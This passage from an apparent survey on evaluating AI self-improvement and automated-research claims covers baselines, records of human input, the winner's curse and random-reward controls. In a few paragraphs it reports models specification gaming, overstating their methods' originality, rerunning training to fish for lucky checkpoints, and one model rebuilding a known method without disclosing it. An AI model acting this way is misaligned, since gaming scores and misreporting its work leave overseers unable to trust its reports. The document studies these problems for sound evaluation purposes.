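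### Classical tuning and code-editing agents

Best-of-N and refinement both depend on an LLM. For autoresearch, the program in which an LLM edits a small training script, Ferreira and colleagues added baselines that need no LLM. They compared nine methods, gave each 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and ran each with three seeds. The classical methods could change only the 14 hyperparameters in the script, while the code-editing agent could rewrite all of it.

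The classical methods included random search and two adaptive algorithms. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), from 2011, compares the settings of good trials with those of bad ones and proposes new settings that resemble the good ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes it toward the draws that did best. Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid, Centaur, which runs CMA-ES but uses an LLM on 30% of trials. The LLM receives the current state of CMA-ES and its proposed settings, and may replace those settings.

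| Method | What it can change | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | Nothing | about 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
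| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. The agent with Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the original script by 0.014, almost four times as much as random search, so it was clearly better than chance. The difference between the agent and TPE was only 0.0002, far smaller than the variation between runs, so it gives no reason to rank either above the other. On this task, an LLM that was free to rewrite the whole script achieved about as much as a standard tuning program with 14 settings.

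LLMs did worse when they had to choose the settings themselves. One version stayed close to the original settings and hardly improved on them. Two others, which used an LLM inside Bayesian optimization, ran out of GPU memory on 48% and 61% of their trials. TPE ran out on only 11%, because it learned which settings to avoid.

Centaur had the best result, which suggests that LLMs and classical optimizers have complementary strengths. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61, and the LLM changed it to 64, which suits GPUs better. Even with an LLM of only 0.8 billion weights, Centaur reached 0.9766. But when Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials, the result worsened to 0.9902, nearly as bad as the original script's.

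Two choices in the setup could have affected the comparison. Ferreira and colleagues counted only training toward the 24 hours and excluded the time and cost of the LLM calls, which favors the LLM methods. But people had chosen sensible ranges for the 14 settings, which favors the classical methods. The study covers a single task, and newer models than Claude Opus 4.6 are now available.

### Whether agents do more than tune settings

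Newer models have done much better against TPE on a wider set of goals. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of training script but replaced the single goal of a low validation score with nine others. These include making the model as small as possible, using the least memory and training in the shortest time, while keeping the validation score below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search could run 100 experiments. TPE came last on all nine goals against six LLM harnesses running Claude Opus 5.

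| Search | Smallest model (million weights) | Lowest peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | 50.3 | 44.0 |
| TPE | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Sequential Search, Claude Opus 5 | 15.2 | 0.57 |
| Best harness for that goal, Claude Opus 5 | 13.2 | 0.37 |

TPE fell behind because it could not make the changes that help meet these goals. To shrink the model, for example, agents stored one block of layers and applied it eight times, with a separately learned scale at each depth. No combination of the script's settings produces that design. The tie that Ferreira and colleagues found between TPE and the code-editing agent therefore does not hold for problems where program structure matters more.

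Many of the agents' changes were also useful outside the searches that produced them. Chen, Ge and colleagues collected the discoveries and gave them to a new search for the best model quality, with an hour of training per candidate. The resulting model reached a training loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original script's model, which was the same size and used the same amount of training computation.

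The TPE comparison shows the value of letting an LLM edit code, but it changes both the search space and the search method. Comparing elaborate harnesses with Sequential Search is more informative about the method. Sequential Search keeps a single program, tries one change at a time and adopts those that improve it. It came second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of systems that maintain populations or trees of ideas. AutoScientists, which uses teams of agents, came first with Claude Opus 5 but second to last with GPT-6 Astra.

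Some of these differences reflect how much each harness searched. With GPT-6 Astra, AutoScientists used only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average, while Sequential Search used all of them. The researchers also built Sequential Search themselves, as a baseline for their own benchmark. It is simple only by comparison, since separate LLM sessions propose, carry out and review each change. Their other baseline, which keeps up to four programs at once, did worse with both models.

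Chi, Li and colleagues looked more directly at what agents change in *AI4AI-Bench* (2026). They gave agents ten research repositories, each with a working training algorithm, and four hours on one GPU to improve each algorithm. They then ran the modified code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is the best possible value. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two fifths of all attempts scored below 0.1, mostly because the new code performed worse than the original and sometimes because it produced no model.

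Another LLM classified the changes in 263 submissions. In 141, the agent had changed only run settings, such as the length, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, it had changed how the model learns, through the loss function, the update rule, the data or the training examples. These 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. In the most successful submissions on one task, the agent dropped reinforcement learning, computed the optimal moves and trained the model to imitate them.

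Agents can therefore do more than tune settings, although most submissions in this test did little else. Submissions that changed the learning algorithm scored better, but stronger models made such changes more often, so the gap in scores does not prove that the changes caused the better results. The original algorithm was also easier to beat because nobody spent four hours tuning it for this test, although it had the same 12-hour run and the same grader. An ordinary HPO program given four hours to tune it might have matched many of the submissions that only adjusted settings.

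Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents perform real architecture search. Two LLM agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. In the experiments that Li analyzed, the choice of architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in performance and other settings for 6%. This split mostly reflects the task, where one of the available video models was far better than the others, and does not show that the agents were good at finding that model. The agents also chose architectures from a fixed menu of 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations, so the search resembled ordinary neural architecture search.

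Li's comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.965 for random configurations. But Li started counting the agents' experiments after the last of four bug fixes, when the agents, unlike random search, already had a long record of earlier experiments to learn from.

Two other baselines in the paper did slightly better than the agents, reaching about 0.987 after 50 experiments, but they drew from configurations that the agents had proposed. One of them was the agents' experiments in random order. Shuffling moves some of the late successes to the beginning, so any search that improves over time will look slower than the same experiments shuffled. Li rightly does not treat these results as evidence that random search is better. A fair test would start both the agents and random search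 on the corrected code with no earlier results.

### Why the baseline should use the same model

A claim about self-improvement usually concerns the loop around the model, and a best-of-N baseline with the same model shows what the loop adds. Developers of an LLM search system might object that this baseline is unfair because most of the intelligence is in the LLM. If asking Gemini for hundreds of programs works as well as ShinkaEvolve, that is still an achievement of AI and matters for claims about what LLMs can discover, but it doesn't show that the loop helps.

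Suppose an LLM solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a newer model succeeds in 5% of attempts, this probability rises to more than 99%. Developers who adopt the newer model and add an evolutionary loop at the same time could easily credit the loop with this gain. Sampling repeatedly from the newer model without the loop would show that the loop was unnecessary.

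To measure the model's contribution, researchers have to keep the harness the same and change the model. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, replacing Qwen3.5-27B with Claude Opus 4.6 in the code-editing agent lowered the average from 0.9814 to 0.9770 (lower is better). Comparison with a baseline that doesn't use an LLM, such as TPE, shows whether the task needed one.

Choosing a baseline is harder when the loop also trains the model, because the new weights are part of what the loop produced. Comparing the old and new models in the same simple harness shows the effect of training. Running the new model in the full harness then shows how much the rest of the system adds.

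## Recording what humans contributed

A matched baseline shows what a search loop adds, but both sides of the comparison may rely on the same human work. When Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with repeated sampling at $20 per problem, all the methods used problem statements and checking programs that people had written. The comparison can still show which method searches better, but the shared work matters for a claim that AI made a discovery or improved itself, because a system that needs people to set up each round cannot improve faster than those people can work.

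### Hand-built search spaces and AutoML-Zero

Random networks did well in early architecture searches largely because people had built the cell spaces from operations they already knew were useful. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes such spaces as "dense with good solutions", which leaves little for the search method to do. The paper adds that designing a space takes up researchers' time, which AutoML is supposed to save.

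AutoML-Zero tested how much of this help a search could do without. Its candidates are complete learning algorithms, written as short programs that apply mathematical operations to a small memory. In each program, a Setup function fills in starting values, a Predict function computes an output for one example, and a Learn function updates the memory after the program receives the correct answer. The researchers chose 65 operations at roughly high-school level and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The search used the same kind of evolution that Real had used for image networks.

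Good programs are rare in this search space. Even for linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard hand-designed method, so random search would need about 30 million draws for a 95% chance of finding one. Evolution was five times as efficient on this task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder, until random search found nothing. The search method mattered here because people had not filled the space with good candidates beforehand.

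In the main experiment, evolution started from empty programs. In 13 of 20 runs, it produced an algorithm that beat a hand-designed two-layer neural network on tasks the search had not used. The best algorithm then distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 image classes with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network. The comparison was fair because the researchers spent as much compute on tuning the baselines as on discovering and tuning the evolved algorithm.

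Real and colleagues still chose the operations, the three functions, the possible mutations, the image tasks and the score, and wrote the loop that feeds examples to the program. After the search, they simplified the winning code and worked out what it did. They also had to repair it by hand, because evolved programs sometimes set a value such as the learning rate with an expression that happened to work only on the search tasks. Their framework also ruled out some discoveries. For instance, it processes one example at a time, so the search could not have found batch normalization, which uses statistics from a group of examples.

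In AutoML-Zero's most striking result, evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to change each weight in a network, but the researchers had narrowed the search. They allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and gave each function the same number of instructions as the known solution. The paper discloses these restrictions, and its main experiment did not use them. Someone who heard only that evolution had invented backpropagation would overestimate what it had done unaided.

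### What to record

Human input can enter a self-improvement project in at least ten ways. The control for each removes or changes that input and keeps everything else the same.

| Human input | How to record it | Control that shows its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Exact wording, who chose it and any later changes | Withhold the metric and let the system devise its own |
| Search space or problem formulation | What the system may change, and which formulations people tried earlier | Run every method with the old and the new formulation |
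| Starting system | A saved copy, its score and how people tuned it | Start from an untuned or empty version |
| Hints in prompts | Full text of each prompt and the pilot runs behind it | Rerun with only the task and its rules |
| Evaluator | Its code, plus every score that a person changed | Repeat the selection using only automatic scores |
| Data | Sources, filtering and human labels | Use unfiltered data of the same size |
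| Rescue of failed runs | Each restart, bug fix or piece of advice, with the time | Count rescued runs as failures |
| Decision to stop | The rule set in advance and the actual stopping point | Score every run at the same preset budget |
| Choice of run to report | A list of all runs started | Report all of them, or use a rule set in advance |
| Human work learned in training | When the training data ends, and relevant work published before then | Use a problem whose solution is not in the training data |

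Some of these controls take a lot of resources to run, but keeping good records takes little effort and lets someone else run the controls later. Nobody can test the effect of a hint that the researchers forgot to write down.

Reports can easily leave out that people rescued a run, stopped it or chose which run to report, because these things happen while a project is under way. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), which examines what happens to statistical results when agents analyze the data, explains why this matters. Anyone with the same model, tools and settings can rerun an agent to see which analyses it tends to choose, but they can't do this with a researcher who looked at the first result and asked for changes. A log made at the time is therefore the only good evidence of what people decided.

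Human fixes during a run can make a system look much more autonomous than it is. Suppose eight of ten runs succeed, but an engineer had to fix a bug in three of those eight. The system's success rate without help is at most five in ten, even if each fix took only a minute, because a run that stops at a minor bug produces nothing.

A published paper can leave out how people chose which run to report. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that wrote a manuscript good enough to pass the first round of review at a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. To judge such a result, readers need to know how many manuscripts the system wrote and who decided which to submit. The AI Scientist can also start from code templates written by people or work without them. Running both modes on the same topics with the same budget would show how much the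 templates contribute.

### Hints and problem formulations

Besides the task, ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes the best known result, advice to put larger circles in the center and smaller ones at the edges, and a recommended software library for adjusting the radii. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with one that contained little more than the rules. The system reached its developers' published result in all three runs with the expert hints and in one of the three without them.

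Six runs are too few to measure the effect of the hints. If the hints made no difference, the four successes would still include all three hinted runs by chance one time in five. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which only one method has an expert prompt.

Giving both methods the same expert prompt can also be unfair. With ShinkaEvolve's hints, the best packing fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints after seeing which mistakes their own system made, so the advice did not suit other methods. In a separate test, independent sampling did reach the best packing when people gave it a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centers. A fair comparison therefore needs either minimal prompts for every method or equal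 effort on hints for each.

The problem formulation affected the results more than any search method did. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, asks for a function that minimizes a certain quantity. Mathematicians had already narrowed the search to functions built from a few standard polynomials, so a program only had to choose three coefficients. The mathematicians had found a value of 0.3523, which AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines lowered to 0.3521.

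Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation themselves, allowing more polynomials and rescaling them to prevent numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now all reached 0.3482, so the choice among them made no difference. The human change improved the result by 0.0039, about 20 times the 0.0002 that search had gained under the old formulation.

A worse formulation has the opposite effect. When the researchers limited each circle's radius to 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. These experiments cover only a few problems, and an LLM might well think of a better formulation itself. But in the systems tested, people had fixed the formulation before the search began. In the autoresearch comparison, people had also fixed the 14 hyperparameter ranges in advance.

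### Starting systems and evaluators

A good starting system can account for much of a final score. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, remove this part by measuring how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score an agent closes:

share of gap closed = (final − start) / (best possible − start)

On one task, the system supplied to the agent solves 11% of problems. An agent that raises this to 74% has closed (74 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap to a perfect score. Over all 45 tasks, the best model tested, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap. The formula adjusts for the starting score but not for other human input. About 60 researchers contributed the tasks, each of which came with a working system and a hidden test. An AI system that had to improve itself without help would need to find such problems and build reliable tests for them.

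Prime Intellect, an AI company, has agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a given loss. The agents start with a tuned script that takes 3,290 steps, and they know that a better method exists. That knowledge is easy to overlook as a form of help, but even without details it gives the agents a reason to keep looking when their first ideas fail. Human researchers working on an open problem do not have that assurance. Prime Intellect publishes the agents' transcripts and a record of every run, so others can check what the agents knew.

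People may also have to repair the evaluation during a project. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time needed to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Claude Fable 5 ranked first both at this task and at specification gaming, which means raising a score by exploiting the rules instead of doing the intended work. A loop with automatic scoring can keep such exploits and build on them unless someone checks the results. Anyone who calls such a project autonomous should therefore say how many scores people changed.

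### Knowledge from training

An LLM is trained on much of the published research before a project starts. If it proposes a good technique, it may have worked the technique out or reproduced it from its training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that the research group Epoch AI designed to distinguish these two possibilities. Epoch AI picked a recent human invention that two models had never seen and asked the models to find something equally good.

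The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for the later stages of training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. At similar training times, and counting only the part of the method that followed the rules, Sol achieved 15% of the gain, seemingly by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

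Both models described their methods as more original and more effective than they were. They had also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Humans had to check these claims, and that work belongs under "evaluator" in a record of human input.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for "SDPO", but it did not mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that Astra's score came mostly from memory. Astra's search makes this likely, but the newer models are also more capable in general, so the difference in scores does not measure the value of the knowledge alone. A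 better control is to give the paper to a model that had not seen it. Epoch AI did this with Fable 5, which still did not match the original result, so the models had trouble carrying out the method even when they knew it.

The experiment involved only one invention, which Epoch AI chose because human researchers had already succeeded in producing it. Many human teams given the same task and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably have failed too. The results are good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a published-quality invention on request, but they do not show how the models compare with a typical research team.

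### Who chooses the experiments

In Epoch AI's experiment, each agent did everything itself, so a poor result could come from weak ideas or weak programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code. Human experts worked with the same coding model, so a difference in results should come from the choice of experiments. People often contribute this choice when they work with AI agents.

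The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, and each attempt can use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task for comparison. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

If an expert needs the full 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. If anything, the comparison understates the models' performance, because it used the best expert attempt and the average model attempt. The best available model's multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final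 scores relative to the experts' have not accelerated in this way, doubling about every 15 months since 2023, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result.

People still chose the problems and supplied a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the value of that measure by hiding it on four of the tasks. The agents knew that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it, and they had no validation data. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. A clear metric seems to have helped about as much as doubling the compute, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts in the comparison still had the metric, so the lower figures do not fairly compare models with people. The experiment is a good example of how to control for the objective and the evaluator,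 and most projects could easily copy it.

The researchers also had another model classify 540 submissions by how much they borrowed from published work. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined several known techniques, and a few changed a technique's structure. None of these submissions, nor any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, contained a component new to the literature. This fits a finding cited by *rTaste* (2026), another test of research judgment, that the ideas agents generate tend to stay close to the papers they start from. But the human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined techniques and 8% changed a technique's structure. A short project with a fixed goal gives anyone little reason to invent, so the result does not show that models are less inventive than people.

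### Whether earlier work should count against an AI system

The experts' results support the objection that recording so much human input is unfair because all research builds on earlier work. Human scientists learn from textbooks, inherit their problems and software from others, and still get credit for their discoveries. The experts in TasteVal spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field before starting. If a person and a model relied on the same papers, it would be a double standard to call only the person's result original.

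The objection is right about credit, which is recognition for producing an idea or a result. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* goes further and argues that reinforcement learning on checkable answers creates new knowledge through variation and selection, rather than just recombining what was in the training data. But a claim of self-improvement usually depends less on credit than on autonomy and marginal contribution. Autonomy is how much of the work the system did without people stepping in. Marginal contribution is how much worse the result would have been without a particular contributor, with everything else unchanged.

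A system's autonomy, its credit for the method and its marginal contribution can differ completely. GPT-6 Astra worked on Epoch AI's task with a lot of autonomy, but most of the credit for its method belongs to the people who invented SDPO. Its marginal contribution was nil for anyone who could use the published method, because that method scored higher. In the work on the uncertainty inequality, by contrast, the search programs were useful for finding the coefficients, but replacing ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling would have changed nothing.

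Marginal contributions also depend on the order in which people measure them. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, with a list of every improvement and the time it saved. The optimizer Muon, a human contribution, cut training time by 21%, and four recent entries are tagged as AI-assisted. The list is an excellent record, but each saving is relative to the improvements already made.

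Suppose training takes 20 minutes. A new optimizer from a human researcher would cut this to 15 minutes, faster code from an agent would cut it to 16, and both together would cut it to 13. If the optimizer is added first, it saves five minutes and the agent's code saves two more. If the code is added first, it saves four minutes and the optimizer saves three more. Both ways of dividing the credit are correct, so the clearest report gives the training time with neither change, with each one alone and with both.

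The record should also show how much of a loop's progress came from existing human work, because readers need this to judge whether the loop will keep improving. An agent that applies published techniques to a system that lacks them can make fast progress until it has used the good ones. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress on their own benchmark may slow if further gains require new ideas.

### A sample record

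Ordinary disclosure statements contain some of the necessary information. Ntampaka (2026) suggests in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* that researchers state which tool and version they used, what they used it for, which outputs they accepted or rejected, and how they changed them. The survey *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) distinguishes "high" human involvement, where the author provides most of the contribution and initiative, from "low" involvement, where the AI does. A single label is too coarse for a self-improvement project, where people may write none of the code but design the whole evaluation.

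The record below is for an invented project. An agent edited a training script in six runs and cut the average training time from 60 minutes to 48. With one hint removed from the prompt, the average was 53 minutes, so 5 of the 12 minutes saved depended on that hint. The record would support the claim that the agent can speed up a well-tuned script with some expert guidance, but not that it did so unaided. Two of the inputs remain untested.

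| Human input | What people supplied | Control and result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Shortest time to reach a fixed validation loss on one GPU | Not tested |
| Formulation | Agent may edit the script but not the data or the model's size | Allowing changes to only 12 hyperparameters: 54 minutes |
| Starting system | Script that two engineers had tuned for three weeks; 60 minutes | Starting from the untuned script (80 minutes): 62 minutes |
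| Hints | One sentence recommending a type of optimizer | Three further runs without it: average 53 minutes |
| Evaluator | Automatic timer; an engineer checked 40 candidates and rejected six for skipping validation data | Automatic scores alone: an invalid script "wins" with 31 minutes |
| Data | Public text, filtered by another team | Not tested |
| Rescue | Engineer restarted two of the six runs after crashes | Counting these as failures: four of six runs succeeded |
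| Stopping | Preset limit of 300 experiments; the team let one run continue to 400 | At 300 experiments, that run had reached 49 minutes, not 46; average of all six: 48.5 minutes |
| Choice of run | None; the team reports all six | Best run alone: 45 minutes |
| Work learned in training | Paper on the optimizer, published before the model's training data ends; the agent cites it | Older model trained before the paper: 55 minutes, though it is also less capable |

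## Ruling out luck and selection

In the invented project above, a team that reported only the best of the six runs would have overstated its result by three minutes because of luck. Picking the top-scoring candidate within a run also inflates the result, because that candidate was usually lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can make a loop appear to progress when it has improved nothing.

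### Apparent progress without improvement

Chen and colleagues, who carried out the census of published claims, calculated how much apparent progress selection alone would produce. They imagine a loop in which every proposal is exactly as good as the initial system. The loop scores the initial system once, then scores N proposals in turn and accepts a proposal if it scores higher than the current system. Each score is the true performance plus an independent random error drawn from the same distribution.

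The current system in such a loop always holds the highest score so far. Proposal number i replaces it only by getting the highest of i + 1 scores: its own, those of the earlier proposals and that of the initial system. Each of these is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(i + 1). Adding up the probabilities for all N proposals gives

expected accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

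The apparent gain is the highest of the N + 1 scores minus the initial system's score. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

expected apparent gain = σ · m(N + 1)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The initial system's own error is zero on average, so it does not change the result.

Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its score then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After 99 useless proposals, the loop will have accepted about four, and the development score will have risen from 50% to about 62.5%.

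| Useless proposals | Expected accepted changes | Expected apparent gain | Gain if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.98σ | 9.9 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51σ | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.24σ | 16.2 points |

The gain depends on how many candidates the loop scored, including rejected ones, and not on the number of rounds. Accepted changes tend to come early. Of the 4.2 expected among 99 proposals, 1.9 come from the first nine. The development score therefore rises quickly and then levels off, much as it would in a successful search where further improvements were getting harder to find. A test on held-out tasks would show an average gain of zero, provided its errors average zero for every system.

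These figures are only a reference point, because real loops depart from the assumptions in ways that can make the apparent gain larger or smaller. Most loops test every candidate on the same tasks, so the errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the apparent gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the 12.5-point gain but leave the expected number of accepted changes at 4.2. With perfectly correlated errors, all the scores would tie and the loop would accept nothing. Requiring a minimum margin also reduces false gains, and so do proposals that make the system worse, since they are rarely accepted. But a model that is given its earlier scores can adapt to peculiarities of the development tasks, which can push the apparent gain above the formula's prediction.

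The number of accepted changes also depends on whether the loop retests the current system before every comparison. A loop that does would accept about half of all useless proposals, or 50 out of 99. A count of accepted changes, such as the one for AIDE², therefore means little without the acceptance rule and the number of candidates.

Chen and colleagues found signs of the winner's curse in published experiments. In Athanor, a system for automated research on training language models, the researchers retested 23 of the best candidates with new seeds. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. A split this lopsided would be very unlikely if the first scores had not been lucky (p = 0.003).

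### Harnesses chosen on three noisy tests

Gideoni and colleagues measured the effect on agents' harnesses. They used independent sampling, ShinkaEvolve, and Hu and colleagues' meta agent to search for a harness that would help a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each harness could call the model up to ten times per question. The searches ran each candidate three times on the 2024 questions and chose the most accurate one, which the researchers then tested on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they used a majority vote, in which they asked the model the same question five or ten times and took the most common answer.

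The harnesses from all three searches scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, and did worse than the majority vote. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the majority vote scored only about 5 points lower on them. The researchers then ran the chosen harnesses ten times on each set. Harder questions cannot explain why accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower in these runs than the searches had reported.

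The null-loop formula gives a fall of about the right size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so with only three it is at least 2.2 points. Independent sampling tried 50 harnesses. If all 50 were equally good, the best would score about 5 points too high by chance.

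Testing every candidate 60 times would cost more than 20 times as much, so the researchers recommend testing in stages. The search tests every candidate with few repetitions, then retests the best ones, such as the top 20%, with many more. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every candidate the longer test. With staged testing, independent sampling found a harness that beat all those chosen without staged testing. That harness did about as well as a majority vote of ten, which requires no search.

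They also suggest comparing harnesses by how often a single run of one would beat a single run of the other, because averages can mislead. Suppose one harness always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The erratic one has a slightly higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. The steady harness is better for someone who will run it only once, though the average is still the better guide for daily use.

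### Null controls and random rewards

A null control estimates the false gain without assumptions about the errors. It runs the same loop with the same budget, but with shuffled scores or proposals that cannot help. If the real loop gains 12 points and the null control gains 9, at most a small part of the gain comes from the feedback. In the census, only 17 of 90 studies reported such a control, though the human-coded sample suggests the true share is higher.

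Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known null control in this field in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained language models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Normally a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. In the control, a virtual coin flip decided the reward, so the reward contained no information about mathematics.

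Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 test. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for matching selected wrong answers by 24.1. On this model and test, correct rewards therefore added only about 8 points more than random rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. Correct rewards had a clear advantage for Qwen on the 2025 AIME questions, which are newer than its training data.

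Unlike the false gain in the null loop, this one would have appeared again on retesting, because the trained model really did answer more of the test questions correctly. The control shows that most of the improvement did not depend on the information in the rewards, which testing the finished model could not have revealed.

Part of the explanation is that training changed how the model wrote its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were correct more often than the ones without code. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90%. Shao and colleagues got much of the benefit without training by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4%. This supports the view of Chandak and colleagues that a trained model should at least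 beat a well-prompted version of the original.

It is less clear why random rewards would favor code. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore reinforce what the model already tends to do. When the researchers turned clipping off, the gain disappeared in their main comparison, but in further runs with other seeds, performance rose or fell by chance.

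Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison over several runs and reached the opposite conclusion. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also saw gains outside the Qwen family, including in a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning, which improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards before its training became unstable. The researchers suggest that random rewards do less damage to models that already answer most of the training questions correctly.

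Others suspect memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to test questions in Qwen's training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a switch inside the model from reasoning to recall. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller Qwen model that may have seen the same questions did not improve as much. But they also report that the models their Llama version was derived from showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so the Llama version's gains do not rule out memorization.

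The cause remains unsettled, but random feedback is still a useful control. Anyone claiming that a model improved by learning from its own feedback should also train the same model with random feedback, for the same number of steps and with several seeds. A result from another model family can't replace this control because the effect differs so much between models.

### Retesting a system and rerunning the loop

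The dispute over clipping shows how one or two training runs can mislead, however carefully researchers test the results. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of σ_test between tests of one finished system, and of σ_run between the systems that different runs produce. The average over r runs, with t tests of each final system, then has a standard error of

√(σ_run² / r + σ_test² / (r · t))

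More tests reduce only the second term. Suppose σ_run is 4 points and σ_test is 2.

| Design | Tests in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, ten tests | 10 | 4.0 points |
| Five runs, two tests each | 10 | 1.9 points |
| Ten runs, one test each | 10 | 1.4 points |

A researcher using the first design would see only the spread of the ten tests and calculate a standard error of 2/√10, or 0.6 points. That figure is correct for the system tested, but more than six times too small for a claim about what the loop usually achieves.

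Testing an agent repeatedly is enough for a company that only wants to use that agent. A claim about the self-improvement loop needs full reruns, like the ones Li and Talwalkar did of their architecture search. Each rerun has to start from the same initial system and repeat every step that involves chance. Restarting from a version saved halfway would not show how much luck affected the first half.

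### Acceptance rules that allow for noise

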